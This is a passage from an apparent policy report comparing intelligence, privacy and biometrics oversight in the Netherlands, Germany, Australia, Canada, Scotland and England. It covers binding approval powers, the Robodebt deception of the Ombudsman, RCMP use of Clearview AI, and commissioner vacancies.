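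In an emergency, the minister can give permission orally and the agency can start at once. TIB then reviews the case, and if it disagrees, the agency must destroy everything it has collected. In July 2024 TIB and CTIVD complained that in most urgent cases over the previous six months, the written request had not reached TIB promptly. The minister took 14 months to reply, although by 2025 most requests were arriving quickly. Agencies wrongly used the urgent procedure in four cases that year, and TIB recorded the breaches without attaching consequences.

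### The temporary law of 2024

The agencies argued that these rules were too slow for investigating state-backed hackers, especially from Russia and China. A hacking group can move to a new server overnight, and an agency that needs new approval to follow it may lose track of it. A temporary law, in force since July 2024 and due to expire after four years, therefore replaced some of TIB's prior approval with CTIVD supervision during operations. The law mainly covers investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes, but its rules on bulk datasets apply to all investigations.

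| Activity | Who checks it under the temporary law | Is the decision binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting a computer system before hacking it | CTIVD, after the head of the agency approves | Yes |
| Adding a target's new number or device to a running hack or wiretap | CTIVD, after the agency notifies it | Yes |
| Keeping a bulk dataset for another year | CTIVD, after the minister agrees | Yes |
| Intercepting cable traffic | TIB, in advance | Yes |
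| Giving a foreign agency unexamined data from exploratory interception | CTIVD, which has five days to respond | No |

The law also lets a minister appeal against binding decisions to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. By the end of 2025 a minister had done so once. TIB had rejected an MIVD request as disproportionate and insufficiently targeted. In May 2025 the court annulled that decision because TIB had misunderstood how much the minister meant to permit and how MIVD would reduce the data, and TIB had to decide again.

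In *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet*, Rijkaart and Brekelmans (2025), the ministers responsible for the agencies, valued the appeal as a quick way to settle disputes. They complained that TIB had taken more than four weeks over a few requests, and suggested a legal deadline. TIB replied that it decides about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's permission. It blamed the longer cases partly on the appeal, because each decision must now address every legal point in case it ends up in court. TIB had 17 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €2.15 million, so a single appeal takes up a good deal of its time.

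TIB once helped an agency keep an operation running. The agency had applied under the temporary law to extend the operation, which was already several years old, and TIB foresaw that it would have to refuse. It suggested that the agency apply under the 2017 Act instead, and approved that request immediately. This avoided interrupting the operation during a possible appeal. But an overseer that advises an agency on how to get approval risks becoming too close to it, as New Zealand's old inspectors-general did.

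The agencies used the temporary law in 70 of their 4,615 requests in 2025, and TIB rejected three of them. Both the ministers and TIB concluded that it was too early to judge the law as a whole, but one part of it may be extended. An earlier minister had promised to filter out traffic from services such as Netflix and Spotify at the point of collection, and the temporary law lifted that promise for cyber investigations. The agencies found it impractical to run two collection systems, so the ministers proposed to lift the promise for other investigations as well, after a debate in Parliament.

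### CTIVD's power to stop an operation

The *Jaarverslag 2025* describes CTIVD's direct access to all the agencies' relevant information and systems. At least twice a year, for instance, its inspectors sample those systems to check how the agencies decide whether to disclose software flaws they discover. The agencies' staff must answer CTIVD's questions, under oath if necessary, and its inspectors may enter any premises except a home whose occupant refuses.

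If an agency acts unlawfully under the parts of the temporary law that CTIVD supervises, CTIVD can end the use of the power, order the agency to destroy data, or both. By December 2025 it had done neither. In its letter to Parliament, published with the ministers' evaluation, CTIVD said that milder interventions had worked, and that the agencies took them more seriously because it could issue an order.

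Outsiders cannot verify this, but a dispute in which CTIVD had no such power lends it some support. In December 2023 CTIVD told the agencies' leaders that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with private companies had no proper legal basis, and it later judged them unlawful. The ministers disagreed. CTIVD took the matter to Parliament in February 2025, and at the end of that year the agencies were still drafting rules for the partnerships. If CTIVD had been able to issue a binding order, subject to appeal, a court could have settled the question much sooner.

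Supervising operations as they run takes more people than reading requests, and CTIVD was not ready when the law took effect. The government had promised it ten extra posts in 2022, but CTIVD had no room for them until April 2025 and did not reach full supervision until October 2025. TIB refused to assess requests that CTIVD could not supervise, so the agencies could make little or no use of several new powers in the meantime. The agencies and their ministers therefore have a reason to want a properly funded overseer.

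CTIVD is also short of people to investigate reports from staff who suspect wrongdoing. The first reports arrived in 2024 and three more in 2025, but CTIVD only began preparing its investigations at the end of that year.

### Automated analysis and AI

The temporary law also covers automated analysis of metadata from bulk interception, such as searching it for patterns. CTIVD is supposed to supervise this analysis with binding powers. But TIB and CTIVD disagree with the agencies about how far a provision of the 2017 Act extends. As of December 2025, the agencies were holding off on the analysis until they could resolve the disagreement, although neither overseer had ordered them to wait.

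CTIVD knows less about the agencies' other uses of AI. In September 2025 it announced an exploratory inquiry into which AI and automated analysis tools the agencies have and what risks these pose to people's rights. It will then decide whether to investigate if the agencies use them lawfully. The idea came from its continuing review of the agencies' data systems, which had already led to an inquiry into how they handle bulk datasets.

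### The German ruling and the Independent Control Council

Germany's overseer with binding powers resulted from a court case over the Federal Intelligence Service (BND), which was collecting the communications of foreigners abroad in bulk. Foreign journalists and the campaign group Reporters Without Borders challenged the law that allowed this. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that German authorities must respect the constitution's protection of private communications and press freedom even when they spy on foreigners in other countries. The court accepted that such surveillance could be lawful, but found the existing rules unconstitutional and gave Parliament until the end of 2021 to replace them.

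The court reasoned that people abroad hardly ever learn that the BND has intercepted their messages, so they cannot sue, and independent oversight has to make up for this. It required a court-like body that can make binding decisions about the main steps of the surveillance, and an administrative body that can check any part of the process on its own initiative. The overseers need their own budget and full access to the BND's material, and Parliament has to ensure that promises of secrecy to foreign agencies do not obstruct their work.

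The Independent Control Council started work in January 2022. The six members of its judicial arm come from the country's highest civil and criminal court and its highest administrative court. They review orders for bulk surveillance before the BND carries them out, and an order they find unlawful lapses. The administrative arm inspects the BND's work and has access to its files, data systems and premises, but it cannot give orders. If it objects to something and neither the BND nor the Chancellery (the head of government's office) corrects it, the judicial arm makes the final decision.

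The Council's original remit covered only the BND's technical surveillance abroad. A separate commission approved the interception of people in Germany, and the federal data protection commissioner checked how the agencies handled personal data. The think tank interface argued in February 2024 that the Council needed reform, and in September that automated data analysis by the intelligence agencies needed legal limits.

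The divided oversight system left a gap when the BND refused the data protection commissioner access to information. The Chancellery rejected her objection, saying the Council had primary responsibility. She sued, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled that she had no right to enforce her powers in court, as heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information* reported. The court did not decide which overseer was responsible for what, so the government could turn away a weaker overseer by pointing to a stronger one.

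### The German reform of 2026

On 13 November 2026 the German parliament, the Bundestag, passed a broad reform of intelligence law by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions (Deutscher Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). The timing was partly due to a Constitutional Court deadline at the end of the year for new rules on intercepting communications between Germany and other countries. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) reports that the domestic agency, the BfV, may now use AI to analyse data and may search the internet for matches to a person's face. It may also secretly enter homes, but only under strict conditions and with prior approval.

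The reform consolidates oversight in the Control Council and gives the Council its own statute for the first time. Under the bill the cabinet adopted in August, the BND would need the Council's approval to disable the computers of state-backed hackers or sabotage weapons facilities, according to Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*. The news report *Kontrollratspräsident sieht in Geheimdienstreform Zäsur* (2026) states that the Council's president, Josef Hoch, saw the BND's planned powers as a profound change.

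Nina Warken, the minister in charge of the BND, told the Bundestag that the reform strengthened oversight, while Clara Bünger of the opposition party Die Linke said the reform weakened it (Hausding 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, sided with the critics in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* (2026). His former office stands to lose influence if the Council takes over, but experts at a parliamentary hearing in October also called the planned oversight inadequate (Leisegang 2026, *Ich habe noch nie eine Vorschrift gesehen, die so offensichtlich verfassungswidrig ist*). Outside groups had little time to study the details. Reporter ohne Grenzen (2026), the German branch of Reporters Without Borders, had ten days to comment on a 707-page draft.

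### What binding power gained and cost

In the Netherlands, binding approval stopped 60 requests in 2025 and led the agencies to correct or narrow well over a hundred more. It also delayed a few operations by weeks, and TIB got the facts wrong in at least one case. The ministers' public evaluation named no attack that the agencies missed because of a delay, although the ministers might have kept such a case secret.

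The German gains are harder to measure, because the case for the Council rests more on its legal powers than on a public record of refusals. It can block a surveillance order before anyone's messages are intercepted, which the data protection commissioner could not do. But its members will now also decide whether the BND may carry out sabotage, and the Council will share responsibility if such an operation goes wrong.

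The Dutch government plans to merge TIB and CTIVD into a single body under a new law expected in 2028. Both support the merger, because a single overseer could follow an operation from the first request to the deletion of the data. Under the 2017 Act they could not freely share what they knew, but the temporary law lifted that restriction for the operations it covers. The merged body would have the drawback Wills identified, because it would have to judge how operations it had approved turned out. CTIVD wants to learn from foreign overseers how to prevent bias. The German Council keeps its inspectors apart from its judges, but an inspector whose objection the Chancellery rejects has to take it to the judicial arm, which may have approved the operation.

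## Australian and Canadian watchdogs and the agencies that misled them, 2015 to 2026

Australia's and Canada's main intelligence overseers investigate and make recommendations, but unlike their Dutch and German counterparts, they cannot stop an operation. Their influence therefore depends on finding out what happened, and both have a legal right to see almost everything. Two other watchdogs in these countries, an ombudsman and a privacy commissioner, relied more on asking questions, and both received false answers about automated systems.

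### Intelligence overseers with wide access

Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) began with Justice Hope's royal commission on the intelligence agencies. IGIS's *The Role of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security* (2024) explains that Hope wanted an outsider to examine whether ASIO, the domestic security agency, obeyed the law, behaved properly and had sound internal procedures. He recommended the same for the overseas spy agency and the signals intelligence agency, and Parliament created the office in 1986.

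The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) can open an inquiry on its own initiative or at a minister's request. IGIS compares its inquiry powers to those of a royal commission. It can demand documents, enter premises that federal agencies use, and summon people to answer questions, and the law protects those who give evidence. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security Act 1986* (2023) also allows it to enter places connected with questioning warrants, under which ASIO can compel people to answer its questions.

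Parliament updated the Act in 2023. Dreyfus, then the attorney-general, said the original law suited a smaller office. He proposed an express right for the Inspector-General's staff to enter any intelligence agency's premises and have "full and free access" to information there. The amendments also removed a condition that had limited one kind of inquiry to matters referred by the Australian Human Rights Commission (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023).

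Canada set up the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) in 2019. It can review national security work in any federal department, so it can follow an operation from one organisation to another. The law entitles it to any information a department holds, including legal advice but not cabinet confidences, such as papers prepared for ministers' collective decisions.

Reviewers with a right to an agency's information may still have to ask its staff to find records, and then they cannot easily tell whether the search was complete. In its early annual reports, NSIRA complained that the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, did not give reviewers enough direct access to its databases.

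NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers national security and intelligence activities and was still in progress in December 2025. New Zealand's Inspector-General published a summary of a similar review in June 2026 (Horsley 2026, in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*).

### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services started in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

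Suppose a student earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job, claims benefits for the other 13 and truthfully reports no income. The tax records show A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would calculate that the student had failed to report A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, or A$6,500 in all. It invited people to correct such figures, but some periods went back as far as 2010, and many people no longer had their payslips. Anyone who could not disprove the figures received a demand to repay benefits.

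Prime Minister Albanese put the number of Robodebt victims at more than 500,000 (*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The scheme recovered over A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, Canberra Daily reported. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019, and the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023).

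The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) shows that officials had known about the legal problem from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that using averaged income to calculate benefits might be inconsistent with the law. A Human Services briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. It also forecast almost 870,000 checks and savings of about A$1 billion.

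The proposal sent to a cabinet committee the next month mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, had intentionally misled Social Services by telling its staff that the scheme would not involve averaging. An overseer bound by an exception like Canada's would have had no right to read that cabinet paper.

### How officials misled the Ombudsman

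The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, opened an own-motion inquiry in January 2017 after widespread criticism of the Robodebt scheme. On 16 January, the Ombudsman's staff met Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services. The day before, Human Services had told Wilson that it was using averaging as a "last resort", which she said surprised her. A royal commission into the scheme later found that she did not mention the 2014 legal advice at the meeting.

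The same day, Social Services asked one of its lawyers a narrower question, whether officials could use averaging if they had no other information. The lawyer said yes in a short email, describing the advice as general and noting that it did not consider where the information came from. The royal commission concluded that the advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

Human Services tried to shape the Ombudsman's report. When the Ombudsman's office sent an outline for comment on 30 January, an official told colleagues it was "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". The investigators were short of time, the official wrote, and could copy and paste the department's wording. Another official objected to words such as "improve" and "clarify" because they implied that something was wrong with the system. Letting an agency check a draft for factual errors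 is sensible, and IPCO does the same, but it also gives the agency a chance to argue for softer conclusions.

On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received on averaging, past or present. A departmental lawyer found the 2014 advice and told policy staff that the request covered it. The policy staff first argued that the Ombudsman wanted only advice about averaging as a last resort, then conceded and drafted a reply enclosing both the 2014 and 2017 advice. But the reply Wilson approved on 23 February enclosed only the 2017 advice.

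The Ombudsman's office followed up the next day. Human Services had already given it the February 2015 briefing, which mentioned Social Services' view that the law would have to change. The office now asked for the advice behind that view. On 1 March, Social Services sent both pieces of advice, claiming that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns and that the 2014 advice was about a different proposal. It did not send the instructions its lawyers had worked from in 2014. The royal commission found that those instructions showed the second claim was plainly false.

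The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by omitting the 2014 advice from the first reply and by making statements in the second that she knew were misleading. It cleared the manager who had sent the second reply. The manager was new to the subject, had relied on other staff for the history, and had told a colleague that the account was true. If investigators had questioned her, she might have sincerely given them a wrong answer.

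The Ombudsman's report of 10 April 2017 stated that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to Human Services at the time of the decision. For someone in the student's position, that information could be a misleading average. The scheme continued for more than two years, until the government's chief legal adviser found that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

The officials' deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's mistake. The office had the 2014 advice for almost six weeks before publishing, and could have asked an independent lawyer which advice was right. On 8 March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in one person's case that averaging could not prove a debt existed. A Human Services lawyer saw no error of law in the ruling and recommended against appealing.

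The royal commission criticised Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, for failing to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation", The Canberra Times reported. It said the Ombudsman's report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" by not addressing whether averaging was lawful. Even an overseer without strong powers can tell the public that a question remains open. The Ombudsman instead published reassurance, which Human Services could cite against its critics.

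### The duty to assist

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty on department heads and their staff to use their "best endeavours" to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that the Ombudsman have another power to obtain information, modelled on the Auditor-General's, and keep a log of communications with the departments under investigation. A log would make it easier to see whose wording ended up in a report.

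The duty took effect on 15 February 2025 under the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The Act also widened the Ombudsman's access to departments' records, according to the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024* (Parliament of Australia, 2024).

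The Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* says officials must act in good faith and give the Ombudsman everything that could reasonably be relevant, even if the Ombudsman did not specifically ask for it. Department heads must provide "full, free and direct access to relevant records", for example by lending investigators a device that connects to the department's systems. An official who does not comply may face disciplinary action, and anyone who withholds reasonable facilities and assistance could commit an offence (Wong, in *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat*).

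If these rules had applied in 2017, they would have undermined the argument that the 2014 advice fell outside the first request. They might have had less effect on the second reply, because knowingly giving false information to a federal body could already be a crime, and another duty to be honest may not deter someone prepared to lie.

Direct access to records would probably have helped more. On 28 February 2017, the day before the second reply, the Social Services lawyer wrote in an email that the department's position had apparently changed but the legal position had not. She also wrote that she understood someone at deputy secretary level had decided to withhold the 2014 advice. An investigator who could search the department's email might have found both statements within hours.

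The Ombudsman also had a power it had not used. On 22 February, the same lawyer had told colleagues that the request for legal advice was informal, but that the Ombudsman could issue a formal notice, which would leave very few grounds for withholding anything.

The royal commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions, including their technical workings and fairness. This would make oversight less dependent on truthful answers from agencies. Such an auditor could have run the averaging formula on the records of people with irregular earnings and seen it produce false debts, which would have been evidence against the claim that the debts were accurate. It would still have needed lawyers to say whether the scheme was lawful.

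Punishment for misleading the Ombudsman has been slow and limited. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the officials the royal commission had referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a different decision-maker reopened the matter. The finding against Wilson came in March 2026, nine years after the events, when she and Withnell had both retired. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. Key admissions they made during its investigation could not have been used in a criminal trial. A power to compel testimony can therefore help establish the facts without making a conviction more likely.

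### The Canadian police and Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied more than three billion images from websites without people's consent. Its customers could upload a photograph of someone and receive pictures of similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police force, bought two licences in October 2019, and its staff also opened 17 free trial accounts.

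According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021), the Commissioner's office asked the RCMP on 29 January 2020 whether it used Clearview. The RCMP said it did not, and promised to assess the privacy risks before using any facial recognition. In February, news broke that someone had stolen Clearview's client list. The RCMP was on the list and corrected its answer.

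The RCMP said its privacy staff had consulted internal technical experts, none of whom knew about the accounts. Officers in five divisions had accounts, but the force had no system for tracking new investigative technology. The Commissioner's office did not accuse the RCMP of lying. Unlike MI5's false statements about Agent X, the RCMP's answer appears to have been an honest mistake, and a threat of punishment would not have prevented it. Preventing it would have required an accurate list of the tools officers used, and a rule that nobody could start a free trial without adding the tool to the list.

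In May 2020 the RCMP gave the Commissioner's office a count of its "uses" of Clearview, based partly on what staff remembered.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Identifying victims of child sexual exploitation | 19 |
| Trying to find known suspects | 14 |
| Testing, such as searches for officers' own faces | 45 |
| Total uses reported by the RCMP | 78 |
| Searches in Clearview's own records | 521 |

The RCMP said that one "use" could involve several searches, for instance with photographs of the same child at different ages. The Commissioner's office thought this possible but did not accept it as an explanation for the searches. It concluded that the RCMP had not explained about 85% of them, and could not even say that they were all for police work. Only about 6% of all the searches came from the accounts labelled for identifying victims, although the RCMP had said that this was its main purpose.

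The office could compare the two counts because it was also investigating Clearview. By the time the office asked about the difference, Clearview had left Canada and the RCMP could no longer look up individual searches. When a supplier holds the only complete record of what police have done, an overseer needs access to the supplier as well as the police, and a rule requiring someone to preserve the record.

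### A disagreement about the law

The Commissioner's office reported in June 2021 that the RCMP had broken section 4 of the Privacy Act, which allows a federal body to collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of the body's programmes or activities. The office reasoned that such an activity must itself be lawful. In February, the office and three provincial regulators had ruled that Clearview collected its images illegally. The office argued that the RCMP could not lawfully obtain from a company what the company had no right to collect, because public bodies could otherwise benefit from illegal surveillance by others.

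The RCMP replied that section 4 does not expressly require it to check whether a supplier has obeyed the law. It said that such a duty would be unreasonable and that it lacked expertise in the privacy law that applies to companies. It accepted that "apparent unlawfulness" might be a reason not to collect information, but saw none here. It had relied on Clearview's assurance that the images were publicly available.

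The RCMP had a point about the Act's wording, which the Commissioner's office itself asked Parliament to amend to make the duty clear. No Canadian regulator had ruled against Clearview when the RCMP bought the licences. But the RCMP had done nothing to verify Clearview's claim, and it did not start a basic privacy checklist until March 2020, five months after the purchase.

Therrien (2021), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada following an investigation*, called this a "fundamental disagreement". He could not settle it because the Privacy Act gave him no power to make binding orders. During the investigation, his office had recommended that the RCMP stop using Clearview, but the RCMP decided to continue in child exploitation cases and emergencies. The RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021) states that it stopped in July 2020, when Clearview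 ended its operations in Canada. The company left while the Commissioner was investigating it, so the office had some influence on the outcome, but mainly through the supplier.

Quebec's privacy regulator has stronger powers over biometric databases. Organisations must notify the regulator before putting one into service, and the regulator can forbid the database, order changes or have it destroyed. A similar power over the RCMP would have let the Commissioner stop the searches while the two sides argued about the law.

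The RCMP nevertheless agreed to all the recommendations. It promised that within a year it would introduce training, a way to track new methods of collecting personal information, and checks on those methods before officers start using them. It had already set up a unit to assess new technology in March 2021. It also promised to check that its suppliers comply with privacy law, although it still denied that section 4 required this. Unless Parliament or a court decides whether section 4 does, the supplier checks depend on the RCMP keeping its promise.

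## Scotland's commissioner and the empty post in England and Wales, 2020 to 2025

Scotland's biometrics commissioner can order the police to put a breach right and can go to court if they refuse, whereas Canada's privacy commissioner could not make the federal police accept a ruling. The Scottish Parliament created the post in the *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020*, and Brian Plastow became the first commissioner in April 2021. England and Wales already had a commissioner for much the same subject, but a minister appoints that commissioner, and the post was empty for more than ten months from August 2024.

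### What the Scottish Act guarantees

The Act covers Police Scotland, the national force; the Scottish Police Authority, which supervises the force and provides its forensic services; and the Police Investigations and Review Commissioner, who investigates serious incidents involving the police. Its definition of biometric data includes photographs, so Plastow's remit covers custody pictures, which MacGregor's remit in England did not.

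The commissioner writes a code of practice, which ministers must approve and can change only with the commissioner's consent. The three bodies must comply with it, whereas English police need only "have regard" to the surveillance camera code. As in England, a breach does not by itself give anyone grounds to sue.

If the police break the code, the commissioner can issue a compliance notice listing the steps they must take and the deadline. The commissioner can also issue a separate notice requiring them to supply information. If they ignore either notice, the commissioner can report them to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, which can make an enforcement order or treat the refusal as contempt. The police must also reply in writing to any recommendation about technology, and give reasons if they reject it.

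| | Scotland | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the commissioner | Parliament | Home Secretary |
| Term | One term of up to eight years | Two years for the commissioner appointed in November 2025 |
| If the post is empty | Parliament's management body may appoint an acting commissioner | No deputy, so the work waits for the Home Secretary's next appointment |
| Who approves or provides staff | Parliament's management body | Home Secretary |
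| Decisions on individual people's DNA and fingerprints | None | National security cases, and some people arrested but not charged |
| Where reports go | Straight to Parliament | To the Home Secretary, who puts them before Parliament |

Removing a Scottish commissioner requires the votes of two-thirds of all members of the Scottish Parliament. Nobody who has worked for one of the three bodies in the previous year can take the job, and a former commissioner needs permission to join one of them soon after leaving.

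The Act does not require the police to report their own errors, and it gives the commissioner no right to enter police premises or search police systems. The commissioner therefore has to know what to ask for, as IPCO did with MI5.

### What the reviews found and what the police changed

Plastow's office published five reviews and made 18 recommendations between 2021 and 2025, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Outcomes Report 2021-25* (2026). The police and the Scottish Police Authority accepted all 18. People in custody now receive a leaflet, available in 14 languages, which explains what will happen to their data and how to complain. Police Scotland appointed a head of biometrics and started publishing quarterly figures on images and fingerprints as well as DNA.

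In March 2024 the force also stopped taking biometrics from most arrested children unless the suspected offence was violent or sexual. The number of children whose biometrics it took fell by less than 8%, from 2,003 in 2023/24 to 1,851 in 2024/25, which seems a small drop for such a change in policy.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025), carried out with Scotland's police inspectorate, examined Police Scotland's searches for faces among custody photographs on the Police National Database and in a second British database, used to help identify victims and perpetrators of child sexual abuse. In the year to March 2024 the force ran 4,006 searches, and the reviewers found evidence of 81 matches, or 2%.

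When a search found no match, the usual reason was that the police had no earlier photograph of the person, Plastow explained in a letter to the Scottish Parliament's *Criminal Justice Committee* (2026). But a software fault also caused some avoidable failures. It had left many custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 too poor to search, so a suspect could be on file and still not be found. Police Scotland has since bought better cameras.

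The police could not say how many of the 81 matches had led to an arrest, because they did not record it. They had no policy on facial searches and never audited them. Plastow had attended the force's biometrics oversight board since 2021, but the board had not discussed any figures on how well the searches worked in that time, so his attendance had not been enough to reveal the missing data.

The review called the searches "lawful and ethical", although the reviewers could not find out what Police Scotland had done to check the software for bias. They cited American tests from 2019 and noted that the Home Office had done its own testing. In December 2025 the Home Office published a study by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which found that the software used with the custody photographs was biased. It was more likely to misidentify women, young people and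 people with black or brown skin, and black women most of all.

Police Scotland suspended its searches of the custody photographs at once. It was the only British force to do so, and Plastow saw this as "compelling evidence" of ethical leadership. Police Scotland also gave up less by suspending the searches than some other forces would have. It had run one for every 79 recorded crimes, against one for every 30 at London's Metropolitan Police, and few of its searches had produced a lead. The review documented this, which may have made the decision easier. But the laboratory found the bias, and none of the review's four recommendations was to run a test.

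### How far to trust a clean record

By the end of 2025 Plastow had issued one information notice, about storing biometric data in the cloud, and no compliance notices. Six people had complained under the code, and he had upheld none of their complaints. The *Outcomes Report* takes the small number of complaints as confirmation that the police were acting lawfully and ethically. New Zealand's old inspectors-general made the same inference. It is just as unreliable here, because few people learn that a search has picked them out.

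The office also assessed all three bodies twice and found that they complied with the code, but the first round relied on self-assessments, which the office then checked. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) made Police Scotland's second pass conditional on the force carrying out four recommendations on how long it keeps data.

Compliance with the code is also weak evidence that the police do the basic work well. A review in March 2026 found that they might be failing to fingerprint more than 12,000 people a year, including some arrested for serious crimes, and were losing other records through unauthorised deletion (Biometric Update, *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reviews fingerprinting in policing*).

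Webster, the commissioner for England and Wales, sits on Plastow's advisory board and admires much of the office's work. But he argued in *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner review of functions consultation response* (2026) that occasional reviews of single topics cannot replace regular inspections. He also suggested considering whether the commissioner should be able to insist on periodic independent tests of new technology.

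Both would need more people. Plastow had three staff in March 2026 and has relied on secondments. From July 2024 to May 2025 the office's director was a senior officer on loan from Police Scotland, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25*. The director helped produce the facial search review, and so helped to judge their own force. The Act bars recent police employees from becoming commissioner but not from joining the staff.

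Webster also worries that the commissioner's duty to "support and promote" good practice ties the office too closely to the police. The wording is less troubling than he suggests, because the duty under the Act is to promote lawful, effective and ethical practices, not the technology itself. The two are harder to separate in practice. Plastow has publicly backed live facial recognition as a legitimate policing tool, while arguing that Parliament should pass a law before the police use it.

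### Where the Scottish remit stops

The commissioner does not oversee prisons, forensic science methods or cameras run by councils and private owners. Scotland's strategy for public cameras dates from 2011, before live facial recognition was a practical option for the police. Liang (2026) reported in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* that Plastow has called for a new strategy.

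Ministers can add bodies to the list by regulations, if the Scottish Parliament approves. The Scottish Government's summary of consultation responses, *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner*, reported that most respondents wanted the office to oversee more bodies. Ministers agreed in November 2026 to consider adding prisons (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Extending biometrics oversight to prisons in Scotland would strengthen security, says Commissioner*).

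National security is also outside the Scottish commissioner's remit. If Police Scotland wants to keep an unconvicted person's DNA or fingerprints on those grounds, the commissioner for England and Wales reviews the decision. While that post was vacant, nobody reviewed these Scottish decisions either.

### The plan to abolish the English post

The previous British government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have abolished both halves of the English office and transferred the biometrics casework to IPCO. The government argued that the commissioner duplicated other regulators' work and that having fewer regulators would be simpler.

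This argument had some force. The Information Commissioner already enforced data protection law on police databases and cameras, and Webster himself calls the British system complex. IPCO has a deputy commissioner and more than a dozen judges, so its casework would continue if one person left.

Plastow and Fraser Sampson, then the commissioner for England and Wales, objected jointly. Plastow described the plan as part of a broader strategy to erode human rights, but that claim about motives does not address the point about duplication. A better reply is that the bill would have moved only the casework to IPCO. It would have left cameras largely to data protection law, as in Scotland, where Webster sees "a lack of governance" over the images they produce. Webster holds the post that the bill would have abolished, but Plastow wants to fill the same gap.

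The bill fell in May 2024, when Parliament closed for a general election, but the office had already begun to wind down. Whitelaw (2026) explains in *Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report* that the office had left some casework figures out of its previous annual report because it expected to close. In January 2024 the commissioner, Tony Eastaugh, had also asked another body to take over monitoring DNA samples that police keep longer than usual as possible evidence. The office resumed this monitoring two years later.

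### The vacancy and the backlog

Eastaugh left in August 2024. The new government had dropped the abolition plan, but it appointed nobody until Francesca Whitelaw, a barrister, became interim Biometrics Commissioner on 1 July 2025. Her appointment did not cover surveillance cameras, so that role stayed vacant until Webster began a two-year term in both roles on 1 November.

While the post was empty, the police kept sending in decisions to hold people's biometrics on national security grounds. The office's staff prepared recommendations, but there was no commissioner to consider them. About 550 decisions were waiting when Whitelaw arrived. By 30 October she had reviewed 136, but the backlog had grown to 677. If every case she reviewed left the queue, about 260 new ones joined it in four months, almost twice as many as she reviewed.

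The vacancy was one of several causes. Chief officers made about 30 of these decisions a month in the last nine months of 2023 and about 43 a month over the following 15 months. Whitelaw also had to complete security procedures before she could start on the national security cases, and the computer system slowed her down.

Police could lawfully keep the material until a commissioner reviewed it, so the delay mainly harmed people whose records the police should have destroyed. Whitelaw approved 115 of the 136 decisions, ordered deletion in four cases and challenged the other 17, which were still unresolved when she left. If deletion was warranted in the same share of the remaining 677 cases, about 20 more people had records that should have been destroyed. This estimate is rough because she gave priority to certain renewals instead of reviewing a random sample.

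The vacancy also put the police at risk of losing biometrics. Their computer system destroys biometrics automatically when permission to keep them expires, and some permissions were due to expire before any commissioner could review them. The commissioner's office, the Home Office and counter-terrorism police had to devise a way to send these cases back to chief officers for a fresh decision.

The second queue consisted of police applications to keep biometrics from people arrested for serious offences but not charged.

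| Applications, 1 July to 30 October 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Waiting on 1 July | 234 |
| Received | 101 |
| Considered by Whitelaw | 138 |
| Waiting on 30 October, as printed | 150 |
| Waiting on 30 October, calculated from the first three rows | 197 |

Whitelaw does not explain the difference of 47. Withdrawn applications could account for some of it, but police had withdrawn only eight of the 221 applications they made in 2024. The queue shrank by either 84 or 37, depending on which figure is right.

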